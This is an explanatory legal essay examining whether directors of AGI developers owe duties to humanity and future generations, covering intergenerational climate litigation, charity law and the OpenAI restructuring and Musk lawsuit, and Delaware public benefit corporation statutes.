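Environmental cases are the best evidence of how judges treat claims for people not yet born. In *Oposa v. Factoran* (1993), Filipino children sued the environment secretary to have logging licences cancelled. They alleged that the country's rainforest had shrunk from about 16 million hectares to 1.2 million in roughly a generation. The Supreme Court of the Philippines held that the children could sue for themselves, for others of their generation and for "succeeding generations", and let the case proceed.

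This is the clearest judicial support for suing on behalf of the unborn, but it is weaker than it looks. The constitution already gave the living children a right to a healthy environment, so they could have sued on their own behalf alone. The court also did not cancel any licences. Dante Gatmaytan argued in *The Illusion of Intergenerational Equity* (2003) that the ruling was a hollow victory, because the plaintiffs did not pursue the case after the Supreme Court sent it back.

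In March 2021, the German Federal Constitutional Court decided *Neubauer*, a challenge to the country's climate law by young people and others. It held that people not yet born have no fundamental rights, either individually or as a generation. The state must protect them, but this duty is "solely objective", meaning that it binds the state without giving future people a right to enforce it. The court also refused to hear two environmental associations that tried to sue as "advocates of nature".

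The young complainants still won in part, because they relied on their own future freedom. The law allowed Germany to use up most of its remaining carbon budget, the amount it could emit while meeting its climate target, by 2030, which would have left them facing drastic restrictions in the middle of their lives. According to the German Federal Constitutional Court's *Constitutional complaints against the Federal Climate Change Act partially successful* (2021), one generation may not consume large parts of the budget and leave the next with a drastic burden. The judges gave parliament until the end of 2022 to plan emissions cuts after 2030 in more detail.

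In *Juliana v. United States*, twenty-one young people sued the US federal government over its support for fossil fuels, and the climate scientist James Hansen joined them as guardian for "future generations". They argued partly that the government held natural resources in trust for later generations, as Judge Aiken recounted in *Opinion and Order* (2016). She let the case go ahead, but the Ninth Circuit appeal court ordered its dismissal by two votes to one in *Juliana v. United States* (2020). The majority accepted that some living plaintiffs had suffered real injuries. Water shortages had forced one to leave her home, and floods had repeatedly driven out another. One injured plaintiff was enough to meet the injury requirement, so the judges did not need to decide whether unborn people could be injured.

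The plaintiffs lost because of the remedy they sought, a court-approved national plan to phase out fossil fuels. The majority thought this would involve judges in policy decisions for decades. University College Cork's *Juliana v US* records that, after further proceedings in the lower courts, the plaintiffs asked the Supreme Court in December 2024 to review the order ending the case. The Supreme Court refused, and the Justice Department (2025) announced in March 2025 that the litigation was over.

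A narrower request succeeded in *Held v. Montana*. Sixteen young people challenged a state law that stopped officials from considering greenhouse gases in environmental reviews. The Montana Supreme Court struck down the law six to one in December 2024, according to its *Synopsis of the Case* (2024). The plaintiffs relied on their own constitutional right to a healthy environment, and the court left for later cases the question of whether any particular project needed a greenhouse gas analysis.

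*Held* is a more encouraging precedent than *Juliana* for enforcing a duty to future generations against an AGI developer's directors. A judge who would refuse to supervise a plan for safe AGI might still order the board to conduct a safety review required by the company's certificate of incorporation.

### Why these cases do not bind directors

All four cases were against governments. *A Novel German Precedent for Protecting Future Generations* (Koessler and Araújo, 2021) counts 70 constitutions that mention future generations, nearly a third of the world's total. Most of these refer to a state's duty to protect the environment. Montana's constitution, as quoted in *Climacteric Litigation Decisions Part VI*, puts the duty on "the state and each person", which might include a company, but the provision concerns the environment and leaves enforcement to the legislature.

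Campaigners have also sued companies directly. The environmental group Milieudefensie sued the oil company Shell under a Dutch law that lets such groups bring claims in the public interest. In 2021 a court in The Hague allowed the group to represent current and future generations of Dutch residents, but not those of the whole world, because it thought their interests differed too much. The court ordered Shell to cut its emissions by 45% by 2030, but an appeal court overturned the order in 2024.

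That case concerned Shell's duties to outsiders, not its directors' loyalty. When the charity ClientEarth, which owned 27 Shell shares, tried to sue the directors in England over their climate strategy, the High Court refused permission in 2023. The judge thought the directors were better placed than a court to weigh climate risk against their other concerns. Even if ClientEarth had won, the directors would still have owed their duty to Shell, and future people would have benefited only as a side effect. A certificate of incorporation that named future people's welfare as a purpose would change what the directors had to pursue, but it would not by itself give those people representation.

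### A planetary trust and a Welsh commissioner

Edith Brown Weiss, an American professor of international law, proposed a much broader trust in *In Fairness to Future Generations* (1989). In her view, each generation holds the earth in trust for later ones and is also a beneficiary. She asked each generation to conserve the range of options open to its successors, the quality of the planet and fair access to what it inherited. She answered Parfit by arguing that future generations' rights belong to them as groups, so it doesn't matter which individuals are born. The German judges rejected that idea under German constitutional law, but Brown Weiss's principles could still guide someone pursuing a purpose.

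She also wanted public offices to speak for later generations. Wales created one, the Future Generations Commissioner, under its Well-being of Future Generations Act 2015. The Act requires public bodies to meet present needs without compromising the ability of future generations to meet theirs. The Commissioner reviews their work and makes recommendations. A public body must follow a recommendation unless it has a good reason not to or finds another way to deal with the problem, and it must publish its response.

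The Future Generations Commissioner for Wales can embarrass a public body but cannot overrule it. Sophie Howe, the first commissioner, opposed a new motorway around Newport, and the Welsh government cancelled it in 2019. But the government also cited the cost, so it is hard to know how much her opposition mattered. Offices like hers can also be fragile, and the future generations they serve cannot vote to keep them. Israel's parliament created a commissioner for future generations in 2001 and left the post empty after the first term ended in 2006.

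### What "long-term" would ask of a board

Some developers' purposes expressly mention the future. Anthropic's, for example, is to develop advanced AI responsibly for the "long-term benefit of humanity". Under that purpose, directors should consider the long term, but the wording does not specify how much weight they should give people who will live later.

Suppose a new product would give present users a million extra years of healthy life but take five million from people a century from now. Economists often discount future losses by a fixed percentage a year, and here the percentage chosen would determine whether the gain outweighed the loss.

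| Annual discount rate | Weight given to the 5 million years lost | Does the loss outweigh the 1 million years gained? |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5 million | Yes |
| 1% | 1.85 million | Yes |
| 3% | 0.26 million | No |

Discounting makes sense for money, because a dollar invested now will usually be worth more later. Parfit argued that it makes no sense for lives, since harm is no less serious for happening later, just as it is no less serious for happening further away. Tom could not justify to Mia's children treating them as if they mattered 3% less for each year later they are born. Directors can still allow for uncertainty. If they had good evidence of a 90% chance that people would find a remedy in time, the expected loss would fall to half a million years, and the product would look worthwhile.

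At today's rate of about 130 million births a year, 130 billion people will be born in the next thousand years, about sixteen for everyone now alive. A board that simply added up interests, without discounting those of future people, could therefore justify large sacrifices by its present users for small gains to their successors. But humanity includes the living, and under trust law a trustee may not ignore the current beneficiaries because the later ones are more numerous. A sensible reading of "long-term" would follow Brown Weiss and the German judges, and forbid directors to take benefits now by closing off later people's options. On that reading, boards should worry most about actions they cannot undo. A company can withdraw a faulty chatbot, but if it publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make the model work, it cannot recall the copies.

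Present and future people are most likely to disagree about delay. In the earlier example of the risky medical model, waiting a year would mean 600,000 fewer lives saved if all went well. Those patients are alive now, and some would reasonably accept a high risk for a chance of a cure. People born in 2100 would probably get the cure either way, but a large enough catastrophe could deprive them of everything. In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), Nick Bostrom calculated that, on a utilitarian view, cutting the risk to humanity's survival by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years. The argument for delay assumes that waiting reduces the risk, which it might not if a less careful rival used the time to catch up.

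Living children are probably the best representatives of people who will be alive over the next several decades. A girl who is ten today may live beyond 2100, and she has much to lose from a reckless release. She would represent people in 2400 less well, and she might want a cure for her grandfather now. A developer could also appoint its own version of the Welsh commissioner, with access to safety findings and a right to a published answer before each major release. The commissioner would need a right to sue if her advice were to bind the board. She would also need protection against dismissal, since directors who found her inconvenient could otherwise remove her and leave the post empty, as Israel's parliament did.

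## Charities: a duty to a public purpose, and who may sue over it

An AGI developer's directors come closest to owing humanity a legal duty when they run a charity. They must serve a purpose that benefits the public, and a public official can take them to court if they abandon it. OpenAI's nonprofit is a charity, so its directors have owed a duty of this kind since 2015. Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and later started a competitor, xAI, tried to enforce the nonprofit's purpose in *Musk v. OpenAI*. He lost in May 2026 because he sued too late, and the court never decided whether OpenAI had betrayed that purpose.

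### Loyalty and care without shareholders

Suppose Tom joins the board of a food bank. The duty of loyalty forbids him to sell it his old van for twice its value, and the duty of care requires him to read the accounts before he approves them. Because the food bank has no shareholders, he must defend a decision by explaining how he expected it to help feed people, rather than by showing that it made the organisation richer.

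American courts mostly judge charity directors by the standards of company law, which are less strict than those of trust law. In the early 1970s, patients of Sibley Memorial Hospital in Washington sued its directors, some of whom had ties to banks where the hospital kept its money. The hospital had left large sums in accounts that paid no interest, and its finance and investment committees had not met for about ten years. In *Stern v. Lucy Webb Hayes National Training School* (1974), Judge Gerhard Gesell held that a charity may do business with a firm in which a director has an interest if the director discloses the interest and the deal is fair. But he found that the directors had breached their duties, largely because they had left everything to two officers without supervising them.

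Delaware's Supreme Court took a similar approach in *Oberly v. Kirby* (1991), a dispute over a family foundation's shares. It applied company law to the foundation's directors, but added that people who control a charity have "a special duty to advance its charitable goals and protect its assets". The directors of a charity devoted to teenagers' mental health would have to put that goal first, whereas Meta's directors have no such duty.

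### The disputed duty of obedience

Many lawyers describe faithfulness to a charity's purpose as a third duty, the duty of obedience. In the best-known case, from 1999, the board of the Manhattan Eye, Ear and Throat Hospital wanted to sell its buildings for $41 million, close the hospital and open clinics in poorer neighbourhoods. The clinics might well have helped more people, but a New York judge refused to approve the sale, partly because the board had decided to sell before working out a new mission. He wrote that directors must make sure a charity carries out its mission, and called this the duty of obedience.

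A duty to a mission is narrower than a duty to humanity. Suppose the OpenAI Foundation could save more lives by selling all its OpenAI shares and fighting malaria than by anything it could do about AI. If its directors had a duty to humanity in general, they would have a strong reason to sell. But their duty is to OpenAI's mission of making AGI go well, and they may not replace that mission with another, even one that would do more good.

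The American Law Institute, a body of lawyers and judges, publishes influential summaries of the law. Its 2021 volume on charities treats faithfulness to the purpose as part of the duty of loyalty rather than as a separate duty of obedience. In most disputes the classification makes no difference, since Tom breaches his duty either way if he turns the food bank into a golf club. It matters more when directors want to change the purpose itself. A strict duty of obedience suggests that they should carry out the purpose they inherited, while a duty of loyalty to the charity gives them more room to argue that an old purpose no longer serves it well.

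OpenAI has changed its purpose at least once. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2025) quotes the nonprofit's early certificates, which gave its specific purpose as funding "research, development and distribution of technology related to artificial intelligence". Under them, the technology would benefit the public, and OpenAI would try to make it open source "when applicable". In 2020 the nonprofit adopted a new certificate, which dropped the reference to open source and changed the purpose to ensuring that AGI "benefits all of humanity".

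The new purpose is more ambitious but gives directors more discretion. A judge can much more easily check whether OpenAI tried to publish its technology than whether a decision benefited humanity. California courts have held that a charity cannot escape its old obligations simply by amending its documents, because money it received for one purpose may remain tied to that purpose. Donations that OpenAI received before 2020 might therefore carry different conditions from later ones.

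### What OpenAI agreed with two states

In October 2025 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, agreed not to object to OpenAI's restructuring if OpenAI accepted a list of terms. Under paragraph 5 of the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), the nonprofit's directors owe fiduciary duties to the nonprofit, "the Mission, and the public beneficiaries", in accordance with Delaware law. They must further the mission and act with loyalty and care.

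This commitment is much firmer than the sentence in OpenAI's Charter because it places the duty on the nonprofit's directors. OpenAI also made it in a signed agreement with an official who can sue.

Paragraph 5 does not rank the nonprofit, the mission and the public, although serving one can harm another. Suppose a buyer offers the Foundation a very high price for the special shares that let it appoint OpenAI Group's directors. Selling would make the nonprofit richer but might leave it unable to protect the mission. Under general charity law the mission should come first, since the nonprofit exists only to pursue it. The reference to "public beneficiaries" probably adds little, because the memorandum applies only to OpenAI and the attorney general, and a member of the public could not use it to sue.

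Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, finished her review the next day. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) describes the attorney general as the representative of a nonprofit's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity". This was a press release, so it does not bind a court as a judgment would, but it is a clear statement by a public official that her office can enforce OpenAI's mission on humanity's behalf.

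### An official elected by one state

Jennings answered to the voters of Delaware, which has about a million people, and Bonta to those of California, which has about 39 million. Together, the two states contain roughly half a percent of the world's population.

State officials often enforce charitable purposes that benefit foreigners. If the directors of a Delaware charity stole money meant for mosquito nets in Malawi, Delaware's attorney general could sue them even though nobody in Malawi can vote for her. She would need to know only that the money was for nets and the directors took it, not what Malawians thought about anything else.

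An official will find it harder to represent foreigners when the charity's purpose leaves room for choice and the official's own voters have a stake in the result. Milton Hershey, the chocolate maker, left control of his company to a charity that runs a boarding school for needy children. In 2002 the charity's trustees planned to sell the company. Pennsylvania's attorney general, who was running for governor, won a temporary court order against the sale because it might hurt the local community, and the trustees abandoned the plan. In *Agency Costs, Charitable Trusts, and Corporate Control* (2008), Jonathan Klick and Robert Sitkoff estimated from share prices that his intervention had cost the charity roughly $850 million. If they are right, he protected voters in Hershey at the expense of the children he was supposed to represent.

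California's memorandum also mixes the two roles. It refers to the thousands of jobs OpenAI has created in the state, its contribution to tax revenue and its plans to expand there. OpenAI agreed to keep the headquarters of both the nonprofit and the business in California, as long as this remained compatible with the mission and the directors' duties. Paragraph 6 describes the charity's Californian assets as benefiting "the People of California". The jobs matter to Californian voters but have little to do with whether AGI benefits humanity. None of this proves that Bonta gave up any safety protection in return for jobs.

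An attorney general probably represents humanity better on safety than on sharing the benefits. A catastrophe that killed people everywhere would also kill Californians, so protecting Californians would protect others. But if the Foundation had to choose between clinics in Nigeria and job training in Fresno, an elected Californian official would have an obvious reason to prefer the job training.

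### Who else can sue a charity's directors

California supervises charities from other states if they do business or hold assets there, so OpenAI has to deal with two attorneys general. California law also lets several other people sue. Patricia Guerrero, the state's chief justice, set out most of these rules in a 2023 case about a family foundation.

| Possible plaintiff | When they can sue in California |
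|---|---|
| Attorney general | Whenever the directors breach a charitable trust or their duties |
| Relator, a private party who sues in the attorney general's name | If the attorney general gives permission |
| Director or officer | If they hold the post when they start the lawsuit |
| Member | If they were a member at the time of the transaction and sue on the charity's behalf |
| Person with a contractual or property interest in the assets | If that interest concerns the assets in dispute |
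| Person with another "special interest" in the charity | If a court thinks the interest is strong enough |
| Anyone else | Never, unless the attorney general makes them a relator |

Directors are often best placed to notice wrongdoing, but they are also easy to remove. In *Turner v. Victoria* (Guerrero, 2023), Debra Turner was one of five directors of a foundation created by her late partner, Conrad Prebys. The board supported a settlement with his disinherited son that came to $15 million including taxes. Turner was the only director to oppose it. She sued the other four, who then declined to re-elect her and argued that she had lost the right to sue along with her seat. The California Supreme Court let her continue, reasoning that directors accused of wrongdoing could otherwise end a lawsuit by removing the person who had brought it.

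Turner's victory could matter at an AGI developer. OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive in November 2023, but he returned within days. Three of the four directors who had removed him then left the board. If one of those three had sued under these Californian statutes before leaving, that director could have continued the lawsuit afterwards.

Her position in Delaware would be weaker. Delaware has no separate code for nonprofit corporations, so its general company law applies to them with some changes. In *Schoon v. Smith* (2008), its Supreme Court refused to let a company director bring a derivative suit, because shareholders could bring one instead. A charity has no shareholders, so its directors could argue that this reasoning does not apply to them. Delaware law does let a director inspect the organisation's records for a purpose related to her role, and those records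 might give an attorney general the evidence to act.

Members are the closest thing a charity has to shareholders, and they can bring derivative suits in both states. But many charities have no members, and in others the directors are the only members. Turner stopped being a member when she lost her seat on the board.

The "special interest" rule can let people sue a charity that affects them much more than it affects the general public. In *Hooker v. Edes Home* (1990), a charity in Washington planned to sell its home for poor elderly widows. The District of Columbia's highest court let women who were eligible to live there sue because they belonged to a small and clearly defined class. Humanity is clearly defined but not small, and a person who fears that AGI will kill everyone has the same interest in OpenAI's mission as everybody else, however great that interest is.

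Courts bar the general public from suing mainly to protect charities from constant litigation. Ten lawsuits costing $100,000 each in legal fees would consume half the budget of a food bank that has $2 million to spend. The plaintiffs would include people with baseless grievances and people who sincerely prefer soup kitchens to food parcels, and settling with one would not stop the next from suing. Making the attorney general the main plaintiff avoids this problem, but it leaves the public with no remedy if the attorney general decides not to sue.

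### Musk's claims on behalf of the nonprofit

Musk gave OpenAI about $38 million between 2016 and 2020, including $12.7 million for office rent. He left its board in February 2018. In 2019, OpenAI created a for-profit company and moved all its employees and most of its intellectual property there. Musk sued in August 2024. Shivon Zilis, who served on OpenAI's board until March 2023 and also worked for Musk, joined the suit that November.

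Musk and Zilis brought some claims on the nonprofit's behalf, alleging that Altman and Greg Brockman had breached their fiduciary duties to it and put it into deals from which the two men stood to gain. These claims came closest to asserting a duty to humanity, because a charity's directors owe those duties for the sake of its purpose. In March 2025 Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California dismissed the self-dealing claim because neither plaintiff was a current director, officer or member of the nonprofit, and California's attorney general had not made them relators. Gonzalez Rogers (2025), in *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motions to Dismiss*, dismissed the remaining claims on the nonprofit's behalf for the same reason, and no jury heard them.

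Timing mattered in the OpenAI case too. Turner kept her claim because she sued while still a director, but Zilis had left OpenAI's board more than a year before she joined the lawsuit.

Musk and Zilis had asked California to make them relators, and Bonta's office refused in April 2025. In its refusal letter, quoted in MLex's *California AG refuses Musk requests to sue Altman, OpenAI* (2025), the office objected that Musk apparently "seeks the charitable assets for his own use", whereas a relator normally has no personal stake. Two months earlier, a group led by Musk had offered $97.4 billion for all of OpenAI's assets. Musk's side asked the office to reconsider, but it replied that it had no statutory basis for doing so, according to MLex's *Musk won't get do-over on California AG joining suit against OpenAI* (2025). California continued its separate review of OpenAI's restructuring.

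### Musk's claim as a donor

Musk also argued that his donations had created a charitable trust and that OpenAI had breached it by becoming a profit-seeking business. This claim depended on his own gifts, so he did not need to be a director or a relator to bring it. But he had to prove that a trust existed, and no document set out the terms of his gifts.

Musk relied mostly on emails to prove a trust. In September 2017 he told his co-founders that they should either start something on their own or "continue with OpenAI as a nonprofit", and that he would stop giving money until they committed themselves. Altman replied that he was still enthusiastic about the nonprofit structure. OpenAI pointed to evidence that Musk had considered turning OpenAI into a for-profit company. In March 2025 Judge Gonzalez Rogers called Musk's chances of proving a trust a "toss-up" and refused to block OpenAI's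 restructuring while the case continued. But she accepted that the public would suffer serious harm if a charity used tax-subsidised donations to become a business, and she offered an early trial.

Later that year OpenAI (2025) asked her to reject the claim without a trial. It argued that a donor cannot enforce a charitable trust, and American courts have often agreed. In 1997 Connecticut's Supreme Court ruled that a foundation could not sue the University of Bridgeport over scholarship money it had given. The university had used the money to train nurses and then closed its nursing school. The older rule gives donors no say over a completed gift and leaves enforcement to the attorney general.

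Gonzalez Rogers (2026), in *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment*, ruled that California is more generous about who may sue. An appeal court there had let a donor sue the University of California, Los Angeles for failing to fill a professorship in heart and chest surgery with someone qualified. The American Law Institute's 1959 summary of trust law said that the person who sets up a charitable trust cannot sue to enforce it, but the current version, which Gonzalez Rogers followed, says that they can.

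OpenAI also argued that Musk was not the donor because his money had passed through intermediaries. He first gave through YC.org, a charity that collected donations for OpenAI until OpenAI had its own tax exemption. Later he used donor-advised funds run by Vanguard and Fidelity. Someone who pays into such a fund gets an immediate tax deduction and gives up ownership of the money, but can still recommend which charities should receive it. OpenAI relied on a case in which a donor sued the company running his donor-advised fund over its fees and lost because he lacked standing. Gonzalez Rogers thought that case was different, since Musk was suing the charity that had received his money and the funds had followed his recommendations. She added that the opposite rule would leave many charitable trusts without anyone to enforce them.

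OpenAI's last argument on standing was that California's charity statute did not apply to a Delaware corporation. The judge also rejected this argument, because OpenAI's headquarters, main activities and charitable assets were in California. Her reasoning suggests that an AGI developer cannot avoid Californian plaintiffs simply by incorporating in Delaware.

The judge left for trial whether Musk had attached conditions to his gifts. A donation to a hospital for its general use does not create a trust, but a donation for medical research can. Musk said he had given money on the understanding that OpenAI would remain a nonprofit and make its technology open source.

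### A verdict about the calendar

Fortune (2026) reported that by the time the trial began in April 2026, Musk was pursuing only two claims: breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment (keeping a benefit that one ought in fairness to give back). The jury's verdict was advisory, so the final decision was the judge's.

Musk had three years to sue over the alleged breach of trust. He filed the case in August 2024, so it would be too late if he knew, or should have known, about the breach before August 2021. OpenAI had good evidence that he did. He testified that he began to suspect in 2017 that he was "being swindled". Altman sent him the proposed terms of the for-profit company in 2018 and a draft announcement in 2019. In September 2020 Musk wrote publicly that OpenAI was "essentially captured by Microsoft", its largest investor. Musk replied that the change had been gradual and that he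 understood its full extent only in 2023, when Microsoft announced a further $10 billion investment.

After three weeks of testimony, the nine jurors took about two hours to decide that Musk had sued too late. OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reported that Judge Gonzalez Rogers accepted their verdict the same day. Musk called the outcome a "calendar technicality" and said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, according to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*. The judge thought there was substantial evidence for the jury's finding, and appeal courts are reluctant to overturn findings of fact.

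The jurors stopped at the first question on the verdict form, according to Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026). So they never decided whether Musk's gifts had created a trust, or whether OpenAI had broken the trust's terms. Either side might have won on these questions. The jurors had heard about Brockman's private notes from November 2017, in which he wrote that "it'd be wrong to steal the non-profit from him" (Musk), and had heard OpenAI's lawyer argue that Musk placed no restrictions on his donations.

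The case also did not settle whether OpenAI's directors had been loyal to its mission. Even a complete victory for Musk would have shown only that OpenAI broke promises attached to his donations. The ruling on donor standing is less secure than it looks, because it came from a single trial judge. The Ninth Circuit could uphold the result because Musk sued too late, without deciding whether California law lets donors enforce a charitable trust.

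Musk's delay does not prevent California from suing. State law generally gives the attorney general ten years to enforce a charitable trust, so the state could in principle challenge the 2019 transfers until 2029. Attorney General Bonta also reserved his rights in the 2025 memorandum.

### Too few lawsuits, or the wrong ones

Attorneys general are responsible for far more charities than they can watch. According to Guerrero, more than 110,000 charities were registered in California, with over $850 billion in assets. The attorney general told her court that he could not "work alone", partly because he lacks the detailed knowledge that directors have. A 2016 survey by the Urban Institute and Columbia Law School counted only about 355 full-time-equivalent staff overseeing charities in all the states.

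OpenAI's history offers some support for this complaint. When the nonprofit moved most of its intellectual property to a for-profit company in 2019, no attorney general went to court. Delaware did not announce a review until October 2024, when OpenAI was already one of the world's most valuable private companies.

Once the two states got involved, they took an active role. Delaware spent more than a year on its review and hired an investment bank to examine the deal. OpenAI dropped its original plan to end the nonprofit's control over the business after discussions with both attorneys general. Officials will probably pay attention when a famous charity with assets worth over $100 billion announces a restructuring. The greater danger is that they will miss less publicized decisions, such as a change in how the board tests new models, until it is too late to reverse them.

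Private plaintiffs could fill some of that gap, but Musk's suit shows the risk of relying on them. He ran a competing AI company, xAI, and had tried to buy OpenAI's assets. An order that slowed OpenAI down would have helped xAI whether or not it helped the public. Sending any damages to the charity would remove one selfish motive for suing, but a competitor would still gain from the disruption.

A selfish plaintiff can still expose real wrongdoing. Musk's lawsuit brought out Brockman's notes and a 2018 email in which Microsoft's chief technology officer wondered whether OpenAI's large donors knew about its commercial plans. A less wealthy plaintiff might have run out of money before obtaining such evidence. Gonzalez Rogers treated Musk's bid for OpenAI as weakening his claim of urgent harm, but she did not let his motives stop him from pursuing the trust claim.

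A donor's wishes can also conflict with the mission. Musk argued that OpenAI had promised to make its technology open source. In 2015 many people thought this would spread the benefits of AI and prevent any one company from controlling it. But if OpenAI now had a model that could help terrorists build a biological weapon, publishing its weights might be disastrous. A donor who could strictly enforce such a promise could hold the directors to his view of what benefits humanity, even if they had good reason to think that following it had become dangerous. An attorney general can take such changes into account, because her job is to protect the charity's purpose, not one donor's wishes.

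Fellow directors avoid some of these problems. They are few, they see the board's papers, and they already owe the charity loyalty. But a director who sues her colleagues may lose her seat and her friends, and she usually has to find the money for lawyers. Reformers who want to let more people sue have to find plaintiffs who have enough knowledge and money to win but do not have a competitor's motives.

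### What a court could order

If a plaintiff with standing proves a breach, a judge can, under Californian law, stop a transaction, order the directors to correct what they did or make them pay damages. A director who profited from a forbidden deal may have to hand over the profit and return the charity's property. If Tom sold the food bank a $10,000 van for $20,000, he would owe it at least the difference. The money would go to the food bank because it suffered the loss, not the plaintiff.

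A judge can also remove directors for fraud, dishonesty, gross abuse of their authority or a breach of certain duties, and bar them from re-election for a time. Under the statute Guerrero described, only the attorney general, another director or enough of the members can ask for this, so Musk could not have used it as a donor.

Damages are of limited use against an AGI developer's directors. No director could pay for a catastrophe, and even a large payment to the Foundation would not undo the release of a dangerous model. A court order that stops the directors beforehand is much more useful, but the plaintiff has to learn of the plan in time and persuade a judge to act quickly. Restructurings are also easier to prevent than to reverse. Once investors and employees hold shares, undoing the deal would hurt many people who did nothing wrong.

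A court can also change how a board works without making its decisions for it. In the Sibley hospital case, Gesell ordered the hospital to adopt a written investment policy, required directors to disclose their ties to banks, and told each new director to read his opinion. He did not remove the directors or make them pay damages. A similar order against an AGI developer's nonprofit could require its directors to disclose their financial interests in the business and to record, before each major release, why they think it serves the mission.

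## Public benefit corporations: a duty to balance, enforced by shareholders

An attorney general can sue the directors of OpenAI's charity, but OpenAI Group and Anthropic are for-profit public benefit corporations (PBCs). Their directors must weigh the public's interests alongside shareholders' financial interests. This gives them more freedom to act for humanity's benefit than directors of an ordinary company have. If they neglect the public's interests, only shareholders can sue them for it.

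### The benefit a company names

Delaware introduced public benefit corporations (PBCs) in 2013. Section 362 of the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter requires a PBC's certificate of incorporation to name at least one specific public benefit. This can be any positive effect, or reduction of a negative effect, on people or interests other than the shareholders. No official decides whether the benefit is worthwhile, so a company can qualify by promising to promote live jazz or to help humanity.

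Founders choose the wording of the company's stated purpose and can later revise it. Anthropic's 2021 certificate promised to develop advanced AI responsibly "for the cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity", according to Willison (2026). Later versions changed this to humanity's long-term benefit, which covers future generations more clearly but is no easier to measure. A developer could instead name a narrower purpose, such as reducing the risk that AI helps terrorists build biological weapons. A judge could compare a board's decisions with that purpose much more easily.

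### Three interests and no weights

Section 365(a) requires directors to balance the shareholders' financial interests, the best interests of the people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the public benefit identified in the certificate. For an AGI developer, the last two overlap because its conduct might affect almost everyone, but they can still conflict. For example, a model that reads medical scans better than any doctor might benefit humanity in the long term but put thousands of radiologists out of work.

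The statute doesn't rank the three interests or say how much each should count. Take the earlier example of a developer that could save an expected 160 million lives by giving up the race to AGI and helping a careful rival. PBC directors could justify stopping, because they may count those lives for their own sake and not only for their effect on the share price. But they could probably also justify racing on, if they had honestly weighed the lives against the money. (OpenAI Group's certificate departs from this rule by taking shareholders' money out of the balance on safety and security issues.)

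Directors' freedom to put the public first helps the public only if they use it. *Public Good or Private Gain?* (Lévesque, 2026) compares Google, whose parent Alphabet is an ordinary corporation, with OpenAI and Anthropic, and concludes that all three ultimately settle conflicts between mission and money in favour of money. Three companies are too few to isolate the effect of a legal form, particularly since all three compete in an industry that needs enormous amounts of capital. But the conclusion fits Bebchuk and his colleagues' finding that directors behaved much the same whether the law allowed or required them to consider other groups.

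### No duty to the people who benefit

Under the first half of section 365(b), directors owe a person no duty merely because she has an interest in the public benefit or because the company's conduct affects her, so the public has no claim of its own.

Suppose a developer releases a model without testing it, and criminals use it to shut down a hospital. An injured patient might sue the company for negligence, but she could not sue the directors for disloyalty on the grounds that the company promised to benefit humanity. The directors owe their balancing duty to the company and its shareholders, even though two of the three interests they must balance belong mostly to other people.

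This rule protects companies from constant litigation, just as limits on who can sue protect charities. But charity law gives the main right to sue to an attorney general, while Delaware left enforcement of the balancing requirement to investors, who have much less reason to care about the public.

### The safe harbor

The second half of section 365(b) is a safe harbor. It treats a director who makes a balancing decision as having met her duties to the company and its shareholders if she is informed and disinterested and her decision is "not such that no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve".

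The last condition may not protect the public, although it appears to. Suppose the directors of a PBC could add a monitoring system to its medical model for $300 million and save an expected half a million more lives. They read the safety findings, have no conflict of interest, and release the model without monitoring anyway. A board that served only humanity would have to add the system, and hardly anyone of sound judgment would refuse to save lives at about $600 each.

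However, in *Drakes Landing Associates v. Tilden Park Capital Management*, Cook (2026) treated this condition as the company-law test for waste. Waste is a bargain so bad that the company gets nothing at all in return. The developer in the example keeps $300 million, so it has not committed waste. If other judges follow Cook, the condition will protect companies from absurd bargains, but a decision could still meet it while exposing the public to absurd risks.

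The requirement to be disinterested is also weaker than it sounds. Under section 365(c), owning the company's shares does not by itself give a director a conflict of interest, unless it would do so in an ordinary corporation. A founder with $20 billion of shares could therefore vote against delaying a profitable release and normally still count as disinterested. The rule is understandable because many companies pay their directors partly in shares, but at an AGI developer it lets the directors who would gain most from moving quickly use the safe harbor.

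### Making a failure to balance disloyal

Directors outside the safe harbor will still rarely pay damages. An exculpation clause usually protects them unless they were disloyal or acted in bad faith. If a director has no conflict of interest, section 365(c) treats a failure to balance as neither for the purposes of such a clause. The same rule makes it easier for the company to reimburse directors' legal costs.

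Until 2020, this protection applied only if founders wrote it into the certificate. Delaware's legislature then made it the default, so founders who don't want it must now exclude it in the certificate.

A board that approves a release without asking for the safety results is not informed, so it has no safe harbor. Under the default rule, the exculpation clause would probably protect directors without a conflict from paying damages. If the certificate treated a failure to balance as disloyalty, a court could order them to pay.

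Even then, the damages might be small, because in a derivative suit they compensate the company, and a reckless release that endangers everyone else may make the company richer. The public would usually gain more from an order to stop the release, and neither section 365(c) nor an exculpation clause prevents a court from issuing one.

### A report every two years

Shareholders need information before they can sue. Under section 366, a PBC must report to them at least every two years on how it has promoted its public benefit and the interests of the people it affects. The report must give the board's objectives, the standards it uses to measure progress, factual information based on those standards, and an assessment of whether the company succeeded.

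The board chooses both the objectives and the standards. A developer could make publishing safety research its objective and declare success after forty papers, even if its models had become more dangerous. The certificate or bylaws can require a public report or an outside standard, but the statute does not. Ortutay quotes Sarah Kreps, director of Cornell's Tech Policy Institute, warning of an "echo chamber" in Silicon Valley. People who are sure their work helps humanity might not ask how to measure whether it does.

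A false report can still be useful evidence. If a board told shareholders that the company tested every major model for biological risks, but board minutes showed that the testing had stopped, a plaintiff would have good evidence with which to begin a case.

### Nineteen billion dollars or two million

Section 367 limits who can sue over a failure to balance. In an unlisted company, the plaintiffs must together own at least 2% of the shares when they sue. If the company is listed on a national stock exchange, they need 2% or $2 million worth of shares, whichever is less.

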